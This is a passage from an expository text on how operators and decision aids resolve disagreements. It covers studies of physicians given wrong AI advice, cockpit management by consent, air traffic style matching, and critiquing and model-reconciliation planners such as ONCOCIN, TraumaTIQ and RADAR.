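where every term runs from 0 to 1 and "authority" depends on the source of the record. With a prior of .5, support of .8 from the plant's own records (authority 1) and context of .6, a hypothesis scores .68. Adding a contradiction of .6 lowers the score to .41. These scores aren't probabilities, and the largest possible deduction is .45, so a hypothesis with a perfect score would still have .55 after the strongest contradiction. That is reasonable for maintenance records, which are often incomplete or wrong. It would be too lenient for a direct test, which can reduce the odds of a diagnosis almost to nothing.

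The operator also needs to be able to propose a test, enter the result and see the probabilities change. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians using a troubleshooting expert system. A program of the kind Woods had criticised, which controls what data the user supplies, may never request data about the sump if it is checking for a sensor fault.

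### Physicians given right and wrong advice

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues observed what people do when an AI's diagnosis conflicts with their own. Sixty-eight novice physicians, many of them still students, and 12 experienced radiologists each decided whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. For the first patient, they had only a CT scan. For the other two, they also had a table of lung measurements and a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. One recommendation was right and the other wrong, in random order. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI was 90% accurate. The cases were clear-cut, and the scan and measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

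In the main experiment, with 47 of the novices, accuracy was 77% without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice. Of the 44 people who received incorrect advice, 36 began with the right diagnosis and 24 finished with it, so at least 12 abandoned a correct diagnosis although the evidence for it was still on the screen. Correct advice helped fewer people, partly because only eight of those who received it had begun with the wrong diagnosis. At least four of those eight changed to the right one.

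Jussupow and colleagues estimated that these novices would be right about 87% of the time with an AI that really was 90% accurate. That is ten percentage points better than working alone but three points worse than always accepting the advice.

Participants thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could see how they handled disagreements with the AI. Some compared only their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the AI. One novice correctly recognised COPD, saw that the AI disagreed, wondered how accurate each of them was, and adopted the AI's answer without looking at the scan again. Others ignored the AI, also without checking. Still others went back to the data but considered only one side, either repeating the reasoning behind their first diagnosis or looking for ways the AI could be right. One participant changed a correct diagnosis of COPD to emphysema, which often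 accompanies COPD, because that explained the visible damage without contradicting the AI.

Some participants rejected wrong advice for a bad reason. One decided that an odd value for lung density had misled the AI, although every value in the table supported the correct diagnosis. If the AI had been right, the same kind of explanation would have led her to reject good advice.

The participants who dealt best with both right and wrong advice re-examined their own reasoning and the AI's against all the data. They were about as confident as those who explained the AI's advice away, with average ratings of 3.30 and 3.34 respectively. How sure someone sounds may therefore not show whether they tested both diagnoses or invented an excuse to dismiss one.

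The experienced radiologists were right in 10 of 12 cases without advice, 10 of 12 with correct advice and 8 of 12 with incorrect advice. A difference of two is too small to show whether experience protects against bad advice. The radiologists were more likely than the novices to ignore correct advice from the AI. In a second version of the experiment, with 21 novices and eight of the radiologists, the advice appeared only after participants had seen the other data. Fewer participants based their diagnosis on the AI's answer and more ignored it, but the novices' accuracy did not change significantly.

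Participants could not order another test or consult a colleague. Half of those who gave in to the AI without checking said they would have liked an expert's opinion. The experiment therefore shows how people handle a conflict when they can only reinterpret the evidence they have, and real clinicians may do better when they can collect more evidence.

### Anaesthetic teams with a diagnostic display

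Wolf and colleagues observed teams that could collect more evidence but were under severe time pressure. Fourteen teams, each made up of an anaesthesiologist and a nurse, treated a simulated patient who developed malignant hyperthermia. This rare, life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs at first resembles several other problems. Half of the teams had a prototype display called Cassandra. When a team entered a suspected diagnosis, Cassandra showed the symptoms of that diagnosis and six alternative diagnoses in order of probability. Symptoms appeared in green boxes if they were present, grey if they were absent, and blue if the team had to check them. A researcher in another room updated the display by hand.

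The teams with the Cassandra display checked symptoms more systematically and talked through alternative diagnoses. All of them ordered a blood gas analysis, a test that gives much stronger evidence of the condition, whereas some of the other teams did not. Teams without the display often decided early. Their anaesthesiologists tended to phone a senior physician, but in five of six teams the call did not influence the diagnosis. The anaesthesiologist had already decided and used the call to list the supporting evidence. Nurses in the Cassandra teams took a larger part in the diagnosis and reported a lower workload.

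More thorough checking didn't make the diagnosis faster. Teams with Cassandra took an average of 545 seconds to order the drug that treats the condition, and the others took 519, a difference well within chance for groups of seven. Accuracy couldn't differ, because the simulation continued until the team ordered that drug. The study is therefore better evidence about how teams search than about whether they find the right answer. It also didn't test a conflict with a wrong aid, since the teams usually entered the correct diagnosis.

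One nurse argued for malignant hyperthermia by counting its green boxes and comparing the total with other diagnoses' totals. The count was persuasive and the conclusion was right, but counting treats all symptoms as equally informative. A fast heartbeat fits many emergencies, so its likelihood ratio may be close to 1, while a single abnormal blood result can outweigh several such symptoms. Cassandra arranged the boxes by importance, but a team that only counted them would lose that information.

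Teams with Cassandra were also slower to take preventive action. Teams without it often turned off the anaesthetic gas soon after they began to suspect the condition, which removed the trigger. Teams with it concentrated on getting the diagnosis right first. Wolf and colleagues suggest that asking "what if this is malignant hyperthermia?" might have prompted them to switch to another anaesthetic while they kept investigating.

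## When they agree on the diagnosis but not on the goal or the procedure

An operator and an aid can agree that the tank is leaking but disagree about what to do. Suppose an inspection finds a leak of 40 litres a minute at a pipe joint, and the next planned shutdown is two days away. The operator wants to shut down now, while the aid recommends topping up the tank and continuing to run until the planned date. Another leak test won't help, because they disagree about a later step on the decision ladder.

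### Goals, means, constraints and style

Four kinds of conflict can remain at this stage, and each calls for a different question.

| Conflict | Example at the leaking tank | Question that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The aid favours production, while the operator wants to avoid any chance of the joint failing | How much of one is worth giving up for the other, and who decides? |
| Means | Both want to run on safely, but the operator would clamp the joint and the aid would top up the tank | What would each procedure achieve, and how reliably? |
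| Constraint | The aid's plan needs the make-up pump, which the maintenance crew has taken apart | Is the equipment available, and do the rules allow the plan? |
| Style | Both would top up the tank, the operator once an hour and the aid continuously, and either way keeps the level safe | Does the difference matter to anyone? |

To identify the kind of conflict, the operator can first check whether either plan is impossible or forbidden. If so, the conflict is about a constraint, and there is no need to weigh production against safety for that plan. If both plans are possible, the operator and the aid each predict the results of both. If the predictions differ, the conflict is over means. If the predictions match but they rank the results differently, the conflict is over goals. If both rank the results as equally good, the plans differ only in style, and the operator may as well use the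 familiar method.

A difference in goals can look like a difference in style. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes two aircraft at the same height whose paths cross at right angles. An air traffic controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one ahead of the other, or turn both slightly. Controllers often turn one behind the other because this needs little monitoring afterwards. A program that minimises extra distance or fuel may choose a different solution. The controller is trying to save attention for other aircraft, while the program is designed to save distance or fuel. One way to check for such a difference in goals is to ask the controller whether the program's plan would be acceptable if monitoring took no effort.

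### Why more data can't settle a goal conflict

At the tank, shutting down now costs two days' production. The operator and the aid agree that if the plant runs on, there is a 2% chance of the joint failing before the planned shutdown. The aid treats a failed joint as being as bad as 40 days' lost production, and the operator treats it as being as bad as 200. The expected loss from running on is therefore

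aid: 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 days, and operator: 0.02 × 200 = 4 days

Shutting down the plant would lose two days. The operator and the aid agree on every fact about the plant, but they weigh that loss by different standards. Shutting down is right by the operator's standard, and continuing to run is right by the aid's.

Better data could still end the argument by changing the estimated 2% chance of failure. The aid would shut down only if the chance were above 5% (2/40), while the operator would shut down if it were above 1% (2/200). If a scan of the joint put the chance at 8%, both would shut down. Between 1% and 5% they would disagree however precise the measurement, so a scan that confirmed the 2% would not settle the argument.

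They need to discuss why a failed joint should count as 40 days or as 200. As Rasmussen and Goodstein argued, operators need the designer's reasons as well as information about causes and effects. If the aid's designer counted only the repair time and left out the danger to people working near the tank, the operator has found an omission, which the designer might readily correct. But if the company chose 40 days after considering injuries, the operator is disputing a policy and should take the matter to whoever is responsible for it. If that person can't be reached in time, the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide.

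People with the same training also differ over goals. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots a simulated flight with a thunderstorm ahead near Dallas. Passing north of the storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Layton and colleagues concluded that there was no objective way to say who was right.

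But some of those pilots may have disagreed about the weather. A pilot who expected the storm to grow quickly could have gone south despite having the same priorities as one who went north. Asking both pilots to estimate the chance of meeting the storm on the northern route would distinguish a disagreement about the weather from a difference in priorities.

A goal conflict is particularly dangerous if the operator doesn't know what the machine's goal is. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) recounts the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. During the approach, the copilot accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land using one set of control surfaces while the autopilot raised the nose with another, and they couldn't work out that the autopilot was causing their difficulty. The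 aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots needed to know that the autopilot was set to climb; more readings of the aircraft's angle would have shown them only that something was wrong. A decision aid is different from an autopilot, but it can also have a goal that its user doesn't know about.

### Which constraints are real

Conflicts over constraints are often the easiest to resolve. If the aid's plan depends on the make-up pump, someone can check whether the pump works. If the aid uses a leak limit of 50 litres a minute but the operator remembers a limit of 30, someone can look up the plant rule.

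Some rules have exceptions, though. Smith, McCoy and colleagues distinguish physical limits from "soft" constraints in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same flight-planning experiment. An aircraft can't land on a runway that is too short. But although 33,000 feet was for eastbound flights only over the United States, air traffic control might let a westbound flight use it if there was no eastbound traffic. A program that treated the altitude rule as absolute would never propose a westbound flight at that altitude, and a pilot who proposed one would seem to be breaking a rule. The pilot could settle the question by asking air traffic control.

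Knowing the reason for a rule helps an operator judge whether to request an exception. If a 30-litre limit on leaks exists because the drain under the tank can't carry more, a temporary second drain might justify an exception. If the limit exists because joints that leak faster tend to fail suddenly, a second drain would not reduce that risk.

Designers can also turn a preference into a constraint, which gives it unlimited weight. The planning program in the pilots' experiment looked by default for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation. On one flight, these settings produced a route between two severe storms. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program suggested a route to the west, which Layton and colleagues considered clearly better. An aid should therefore identify any constraint that, if relaxed slightly, would change its recommendation.

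### Comparing both plans on the same measures

To help with these conflicts, an aid has to show the objective it optimised, the constraints it assumed, the predicted consequences of both plans, and the preconditions of each procedure. At the leaking tank, it might state its objective as "lowest expected loss of production, counting a failed joint as 40 days" and add this comparison:

| | Shut down now (operator) | Run on for two days (aid) |
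|---|---|---|
| Production lost if the joint holds | 2 days | None |
| Chance that the joint fails | Close to zero | 2% |
| Make-up water needed | Very little | 115,000 litres |
| Preconditions | Backup cooling works | Make-up pump works and leak stays below 60 litres a minute |
| Constraints assumed | None | Rules allow leaks of up to 50 litres a minute |

Both columns need the same measures. If the aid listed only the production saved by its own plan and only the cost of the operator's plan, it would leave out the 2%, which is the operator's main reason for shutting down. The display should also show the objective, because the table alone doesn't show why the aid recommends the second column.

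The operator and the aid can partly agree on the plan's preconditions even if they still disagree on the goal. The make-up pump delivers at most 60 litres a minute, so the aid's plan fails if the leak grows beyond that. An operator who has to accept the plan for now can still insist on shutting down when the leak reaches 50 litres a minute, the limit in the rules, which leaves some margin.

Westin discusses three types of explanation that such a display could include. A "how" explanation describes the reasoning that led to the advice. A "why" explanation justifies the advice, for example by noting that a turn takes an aircraft closer to its destination. A "trade-off" explanation compares the advice with an alternative, such as turning the other aircraft, which would mean a longer detour. When the operator and the aid already agree on the diagnosis, the trade-off explanation is usually the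 most useful, because the operator has an alternative in mind and wants to know what is wrong with it.

A controller with seconds to decide may have no time to read the aid's reasons, so Westin suggests building them into the traffic display. The display in his experiments, the Solution Space Diagram, drew a ring around an aircraft and coloured the headings that would bring it too close to another. It showed the constraints on every possible plan without ranking the plans, so it could help settle disputes about which plans were possible, but not about which was best.

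### When consent fails to catch a conflict

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. This seems to protect the operator against unwanted goals and procedures, but only if the operator notices them before agreeing.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how thirty Boeing 757 pilots handled conflicts with the automation. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Olson and Sarter varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display design.

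*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier conference paper, defines goal and implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the problem is the clearance itself. It may be inappropriate because it clashes with a regulation or another limit on the flight, or impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. It may do more or less than the pilot expected, or do the task differently. The paper also describes the two kinds of display, one graphic and one in text.

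The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

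That would explain why extra actions are hard to notice. Suppose a pilot approves a new altitude and the system also changes the planned speed. The pilot checks the altitude, finds it correct and has no reason to look at the speed. If the system had failed to change the altitude, the same check would have revealed the error.

The 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which Olson also describes, shows how serious an implementation conflict can be. The crew tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and interpreted the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed, three degrees is less than 1,000 feet a minute. The crew intended to descend and the autopilot did descend, but much too fast, and the aircraft hit the ground miles short of the runway.

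Olson's (1999) dissertation on the same questions, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in the automation and high trust in air traffic control both contributed to poor detection of these problems. Pilots who trust a controller have less reason to question the goal in a clearance. The result for automation is harder to explain, since pilots who distrust it might be expected to catch more problems, but a suspicious pilot who can't predict what the system will do still doesn't know what to look for.

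Before agreeing to a plan, an operator can therefore list the actions they expect and compare that list with everything the aid will do. If the operator at the tank expects the aid to start the make-up pump, and the aid's list also includes switching off the low-level alarm, the extra item is easy to see. Without their own list, the operator might find each item on the aid's list plausible. The comparison takes time, which is a drawback because time pressure was one of the conditions in which pilots missed most.

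### A poor suggestion that arrives early

The operator may also fail to form a separate plan because the aid's plan arrives first. Layton and colleagues studied this by giving their pilots three versions of the planning program, with ten pilots using each. In the first version, pilots sketched a route on a map point by point, and the program calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. The second version could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set on turbulence and precipitation. The third did all this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

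For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested by default a poor route between two severe storms. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it ignored the chance that the storms would grow together. The table shows how many pilots chose that route and how many worked out routes in more than one general direction.

| Version | Chose the poor route | Worked out more than one type of route |
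|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time.

Another flight gives firmer evidence that suggestions influence choices. The program's route passed close to the north side of a storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took it, compared with 2 of the 10 who could only sketch. Most of the other eight stayed further from the storm. All these routes were reasonable, so the result doesn't show that the suggestions made anyone's plan worse.

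Pilots who took the poor route to San Antonio had compared plans, but they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the program's suggestion. Nine of the ten who saw the automatic suggestion worked out alternatives in detail. Several considered the western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then accepted the program's route by default, with no sign of having asked whether the forecast for it might be wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

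Sketching seems to have prompted some pilots to think about the forecast. To draw the next leg of a route, they had to zoom in on the point where it passed closest to the storm, and some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a complete route often looked at it only on the national map, where it appeared clear of the weather.

Planning without suggestions also had drawbacks. On a third flight, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a detour that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, partly because three pilots hadn't checked the winds. One sketching pilot flew around the entire storm system on the way to San Antonio and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Another chose the poor route on his own, one leg at a time.

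Layton and colleagues proposed that the program should instead find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. The pilot would then have to look for reasons to prefer one, without searching through hundreds of possible routes. They hadn't tested this, and they warned that pilots might consider only the routes the program offered. At the tank, an aid designed this way would work out the best way to shut down and the best way to keep running, even if its objective clearly favoured one.

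### Advice in the controller's own style

An operator may reject a good plan because it looks strange. *Solution space path planning* (2026) notes that few decision tools developed for air traffic controllers have reached real operations, because controllers were reluctant to accept them. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers expect tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, but such preferences are very hard to express in the formula that a program optimises. The program's routes can therefore meet every formal requirement and still look erratic.

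Some of these preferences have a practical basis. According to the same paper, an erratic route is harder to describe to a pilot in standard radio phrases. A controller who rejects such a route because "it looks wrong" may be protecting clear communication, which the program's objective does not include.

Westin, with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, tested how much problem-solving style alone matters. He uses the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's apparent way of solving problems and a person's. No existing program could imitate individual controllers well enough, so the researchers replayed the controllers' own solutions and presented them as the program's advice.

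Sixteen air traffic controllers at Shannon in Ireland, including a few trainees, resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft by hand. A few weeks later they saw the same conflicts again, with the map rotated and the place names changed, and received a suggestion for each. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but safe solutions. Controllers had 15 seconds to respond, and none reported recognising their own solutions.

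Participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions (192 of 256) and 56.6% of their colleagues' (145 of 256). They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'.

The controllers thus rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues'. If they would have rejected a quarter of any safe suggestions, style explains only the remaining 18 percentage points. Traffic made about as much difference as style, with controllers accepting 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that busy controllers checked the suggestions less thoroughly and that controllers with time to spare tried out alternatives.

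Two smaller experiments didn't clearly show the same effect. In one, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, and the one they rejected was a controller's own solution. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance doesn't always mean agreement. In the other, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in someone else's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The case for matching an operator's style therefore depends mainly on the first experiment.

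Controllers may have rejected their own plans because a replay from one occasion could include details they wouldn't choose again. Westin compared how controllers had solved the same conflict on four occasions. They were fairly consistent about broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass ahead of or behind the other and whether to redirect one aircraft or both, but inconsistent about details such as turning left or right, or the exact heading. An aid that imitated the broad choices would have a more stable pattern to follow.

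The display may also shape an operator's own style. The trainees had produced their original solutions with a display that showed only the possible headings at the aircraft's current speed. When some of the suggestions appeared on a fuller display that included other speeds, the trainees tended to use speed changes more, and their average agreement was highest for other people's solutions. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they suggest that some preferences change once a person sees more of the options.

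### What matching costs

An aid that returns the operator's own plan can save effort but can't improve the plan. Suppose that in 100 conflicts, an independent aid's plan is better than the controller's 20 times, worse 10 times and equally good 70 times. A controller who accepts 57% of its suggestions regardless of quality ends up, on average, with a better plan 11.4 times and a worse one 5.7 times, a net gain of 5.7. A perfectly matched aid doesn't improve any plans, even though the controller accepts 75% of its suggestions. If the independent aid's plan were worse 20 times and better only 10, accepting 57% of its suggestions would make the controller's plans worse overall.

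In the first example, a more discriminating controller, who accepted 80% of the better plans and 20% of the worse ones, would gain 16 and lose 2. Westin's experiments can't show how discriminating controllers are, because every suggestion was safe and nobody judged which solution was better.

A matched aid can also lead the operator to count a single opinion twice. Westin warns that matching can increase trust in an aid regardless of how well it performs, and so hide poor performance.

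Matching an aid to each controller's style also preserves the differences between controllers. This can be a problem because controllers work in pairs and hand over traffic to each other, so each needs to anticipate the other's plans. A standard aid would make handovers easier by encouraging everyone to work alike, but it would suit some controllers less well and might lead them all to overlook the same alternatives.

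An aid can avoid some of these drawbacks by matching the operator only when the predicted results are the same. If turning either aircraft causes the same delay and leaves the same distance between them, the aid may as well suggest the turn that the controller usually makes. If that turn would leave too little room for a third aircraft, the aid should suggest something else and give the reason. Westin points out that a program that can predict a controller's plan could also check the plan and give reasons against it when necessary.

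He also suggests an aid could match its users' strategies at first, to gain acceptance, and then gradually move them towards better ones. Users would need to know about this, because someone who believes the aid still works the way they do has little reason to check a plan that looks familiar.

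## Programs that compare the operator's plan with their own

If the operator enters a plan, a program can compare it with its own and do much of the search for where the two differ. This helps most when the operator has already decided against the aid's advice. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, saw the need for such a comparison in TraumAID, a program that recommended treatment for penetrating injuries to the chest and abdomen, such as gunshot wounds. Physicians who used its plan as a guide got no further help from it once they chose to do something else.

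### What a critic does

A critiquing program, or critic, has to select which parts of the user's plan to comment on. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, describe a component called a difference analyser. It compares the user's solution with the program's, isolates the differences, selects those worth raising, and searches for the explanation that disturbs the user's solution least. Another component puts the result into words.

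Some critics run only when the user has finished and asks for comments, as a spelling checker can. Others interrupt while the user is still working. At the tank, an early interruption could stop the operator from closing the wrong valve, but it might also flag a missing step that the operator was about to add.

A critic doesn't always need a complete plan of its own. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers critics well suited to open-ended fields because they can work with limited knowledge, and it is impractical to give a program complete knowledge of such a field. A critic with only a list of available equipment could still point out that the operator's plan needs a pump that is out of service, but it couldn't detect that a workable plan was much worse than another.

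Silverman and Wenig also distinguish between an expert who leaves something out because they aren't thinking of it and one who never learned it. An operator who knows the tank has a drain valve needs only a reminder to check it, but an operator who doesn't know that a contractor fitted a second drain last month needs an explanation.

### ONCOCIN: finding the level of the difference

ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised physicians giving cancer patients chemotherapy under a research protocol, a detailed set of rules about drugs, doses and timing. It originally recommended a treatment, which the physician could accept or change. In *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983), Langlotz and Shortliffe reported that physicians were annoyed at having to override the program when their own treatment might differ only slightly from its recommendation. Langlotz and Shortliffe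 therefore adapted the program so that the physician entered a plan first and the program commented on it.

A chemotherapy plan involves decisions at three levels, from broadest to narrowest: whether to treat the patient now or wait, which drugs to use, and the dose of each. ONCOCIN works out its own plan, compares it with the physician's from the top down, and explains the difference at the highest level where the two plans diverge.

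If a physician wants to delay treatment by a week and the program's plan is to treat today, the two plans differ in every dose for today. A list of those doses would be useless to the physician, so the program should explain why it wouldn't delay. If both plans treat today with the same three drugs and differ only in the dose of one, the program can explain just that dose.

An operator can make the same search by hand with the decision ladder, although the ladder's levels run from data to action and ONCOCIN's run from general to specific decisions.

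Langlotz and Shortliffe had to redesign the knowledge base because comparing plans requires more from it than recommending one. For example, the hypothetical rule "If the white-cell count is between 2,000 and 3,000, give 50 mg" may produce the right dose, but it combines a standard dose of 100 mg with a 50% reduction for a low count. If the physician orders 100 mg, a program with only this rule can report that the doses differ, but not why. With separate rules for the standard dose and the reduction, it can report that both plans start from 100 mg and that only its own reduces the dose. The physician can then look at the blood count, or explain why it doesn't matter for this patient.

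### TraumaTIQ: finding out what the physician is trying to do

In ONCOCIN's setting, the protocol already sets most of the treatment goals. An emergency physician, by contrast, issues orders one at a time, often without giving a reason, and may be pursuing several goals at once.

In Gertner's opening example, a resident is treating a patient with a gunshot wound to the abdomen who is in shock and losing blood. The resident decides to order a CT scan to find the source of the bleeding before going to the operating room. A senior physician interrupts to say that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and that the resident should probably also X-ray the chest in case the bullet travelled upward. To give this advice, the senior physician has to work out what the resident wants to learn from the scan.

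TraumaTIQ, the critic that Gertner built for TraumAID, also begins by inferring the physician's goals. One order can serve several goals. For example, a CT scan might be meant to find abdominal bleeding or, in a patient with blood in the urine, to look for a kidney injury. The program chooses between such goals using information about the patient and about what a physician would probably be doing at that point. It updates the inferred goals as new orders and findings arrive.

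Next, it compares the inferred plan with TraumAID's plan. It looks for necessary actions the physician has omitted, actions with no apparent justification, poor choices of procedure, and actions in the wrong order. It estimates how much harm each error could do so that it can leave out the minor ones.

Finally, the program fills in sentence templates to produce a short critique. Gertner wanted it to omit anything the physician already knew, anything that every user would know, and trivial differences in preference. Speed matters because a critique is most useful after the physician gives an order but before anyone carries it out. If someone has to bring equipment to the patient first, the physician still has time to cancel the order.

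In an earlier comparison of 97 cases, expert judges rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plans unacceptable in 4. A timely comment might correct common faults in the actual care, such as risky diagnostic procedures done without justification, missing treatment, and delays in urgent actions.

In her dissertation, *Critiquing*, Gertner (1996) tested whether TraumaTIQ's comments resembled those of experts. Three local trauma specialists and TraumaTIQ commented on the same 97 actual treatment plans. TraumaTIQ made 48.3% of the comments that only one specialist made and 70.27% of those that two or more made.

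The gap between the two figures is statistically significant and encouraging. A program that commented at random would match both groups of comments equally often, but TraumaTIQ matched a larger share of the comments that specialists agreed on. Its assessment of the errors in a plan also helped predict the specialists' overall rating of that plan. Still, it missed about three in ten of the points that at least two specialists raised.

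Both percentages measure how many of the experts' comments the program reproduced, not how many unnecessary comments it added. A program that objected to everything would score 100% on both. The comparison also used past cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have acted on the comments or whether patients would have done better.

### Critiquing people at work

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested what happens when practitioners receive a critique. The participants were medical technologists, who identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack transfused red cells. They mix the patient's serum with several samples of red cells that carry known markers and see which samples react. If a sample carrying a particular marker doesn't react, they can usually rule out the antibody against that marker.

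Antibody identification suits a critiquing program because the work consists of many small conclusions. If a technologist rules out an antibody on weak evidence, the program can flag this immediately, while the relevant sample is on the screen and the technologist can judge whether the warning is right.

One group of technologists solved four cases with the critiquing program, and a control group solved them without decision support. The critiquing group misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005).

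In one of the four cases, the program's knowledge was not fully adequate. The critiquing group still tended to do better than the control group, but a trend in a single case can't show how people cope with a faulty critic in general. Guerlain and colleagues contrast this result with the usual difficulty of recovering from a partly automated system's mistakes. They attribute the difference to people doing the task themselves, which gives them a basis for judging the program's reasoning.

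That is plausible, and it would partly answer Woods's objection that operators can only accept or reject a finished solution. However, the control group had no aid, so the experiment doesn't show that a critique works better than a recommendation from the same program. The inadequate case would be much stronger evidence if a third group had received the program's flawed answer directly.

### Asking a planner "why not my plan?"

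A critic can often flag a step as wrong, but the operator may still want to know how much worse that step would make the whole plan. A contrastive explanation answers "why this plan and not mine?" A planning program can produce one by adding the operator's choice to the problem as a requirement, planning again, and comparing the two plans.

Suppose the operator and the aid agree that a pipe joint at the tank is leaking, and both want to repair it while the plant runs at reduced power. The operator would clamp the joint. The aid recommends sending the coolant through a bypass and replacing the seal. By the aid's calculation, its own plan needs nine hours at reduced power. It then plans again with the requirement that someone fits a clamp, and the best such plan takes ten hours. The difference is

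Δ = C(best plan with the operator's choice) − C(best plan) = 10 − 9 = 1 hour

where C is the cost of a plan. Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, use this calculation to judge whether a step chosen by a fire chief makes a plan worse than it needs to be. The planner has to make the rest of the plan as good as possible, so the operator's choice doesn't lose merely because the operator hadn't yet worked out the other steps.

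A one-hour difference between the two plans may not be worth arguing about. If the aid's time estimates could be off by two hours, it isn't clear which plan is quicker.

Sometimes no plan satisfies the added requirement, perhaps because the plant has no clamp of the right size. The aid should then report which condition fails. RADAR, a program that Grover and colleagues describe, also looks for a small change to the present situation that would make a plan possible. At the tank, that change might be adding one 80 mm clamp, and the operator may know where to borrow one.

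The cost comparison does not explain why the operator expected clamping to be so much quicker. The operator may have a different idea of what each repair involves.

### The smallest correction that changes the answer

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the beliefs that make it look wrong to the user. The model lists the possible actions, with each action's conditions, effects and cost. In RADAR's model, for instance, an ambulance can be called to a fire only if one is free and a road connects the hospital to the fire. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues set out the method in 2017, and Grover and colleagues built it into RADAR.

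Call the operator's model M and the aid's recommended plan π. Let D be the set of differences between the operator's model and the aid's. An explanation is a set E of corrections taken from D, and the most economical one is the smallest E for which

C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E)

Here M + E is the operator's model after the corrections, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The equation means that no plan in this model has a lower cost than the recommended one. Planning researchers call the smallest set of corrections that satisfies the equation a minimally complete explanation.

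In the repair example, both models allow two hours for fitting the clamp itself. They differ on four other points.

| Point | Operator's model | Aid's model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the pressure before clamping | Not needed | 6 hours |
| Testing the clamp for leaks | Not needed | 2 hours |
| Using the bypass and replacing the seal | 5 hours | 9 hours |
| Signatures for a full shutdown | 1 | 2 |

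The operator therefore estimates two hours for the clamp and five for the bypass, while the aid estimates ten and nine. Correcting only the operator's belief about pressure raises their estimate for the clamp to eight hours, which makes the bypass look better. No other single correction does this, so the explanation is "you have to lower the pressure before clamping, and that takes six hours".

Grover and colleagues list three other kinds of explanation, which would give the operator different corrections.

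| Kind of explanation | Corrections given | Clamp | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete | Pressure | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| Minimally monotonic | Pressure and leak test | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Plan patch | Bypass time | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Model patch | All four | 10 hours | 9 hours |

The minimally complete explanation can stop supporting the recommendation when the operator learns more. If the operator accepts it and then finds out that the bypass takes nine hours, the clamp again looks better at eight hours. A minimally monotonic explanation includes enough corrections that the recommendation still holds whatever other differences the operator discovers. Here it must also include the leak test, which brings the clamp to ten hours, more than either figure for the bypass.

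A plan patch covers only the actions in the recommended plan. A program can compute it quickly, but in this example it corrects the bypass time and omits both reasons why clamping is slow, so the operator would become even more confident in clamping. A model patch leaves nothing out, but it includes the shutdown signatures, which are irrelevant to the repair. In a real plant, a model patch could be very long.

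Finding the smallest set of corrections takes time because the program has to search through combinations of them. Twenty differences produce over a million possible sets. RADAR still uses minimally complete explanations, to avoid giving the fire chief too much to read.

All four methods also need a description of what the user believes, which can't be observed directly. An aid built on the wrong assumption that the operator already knew about the pressure would leave out the one correction that mattered.

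### How students used the explanations

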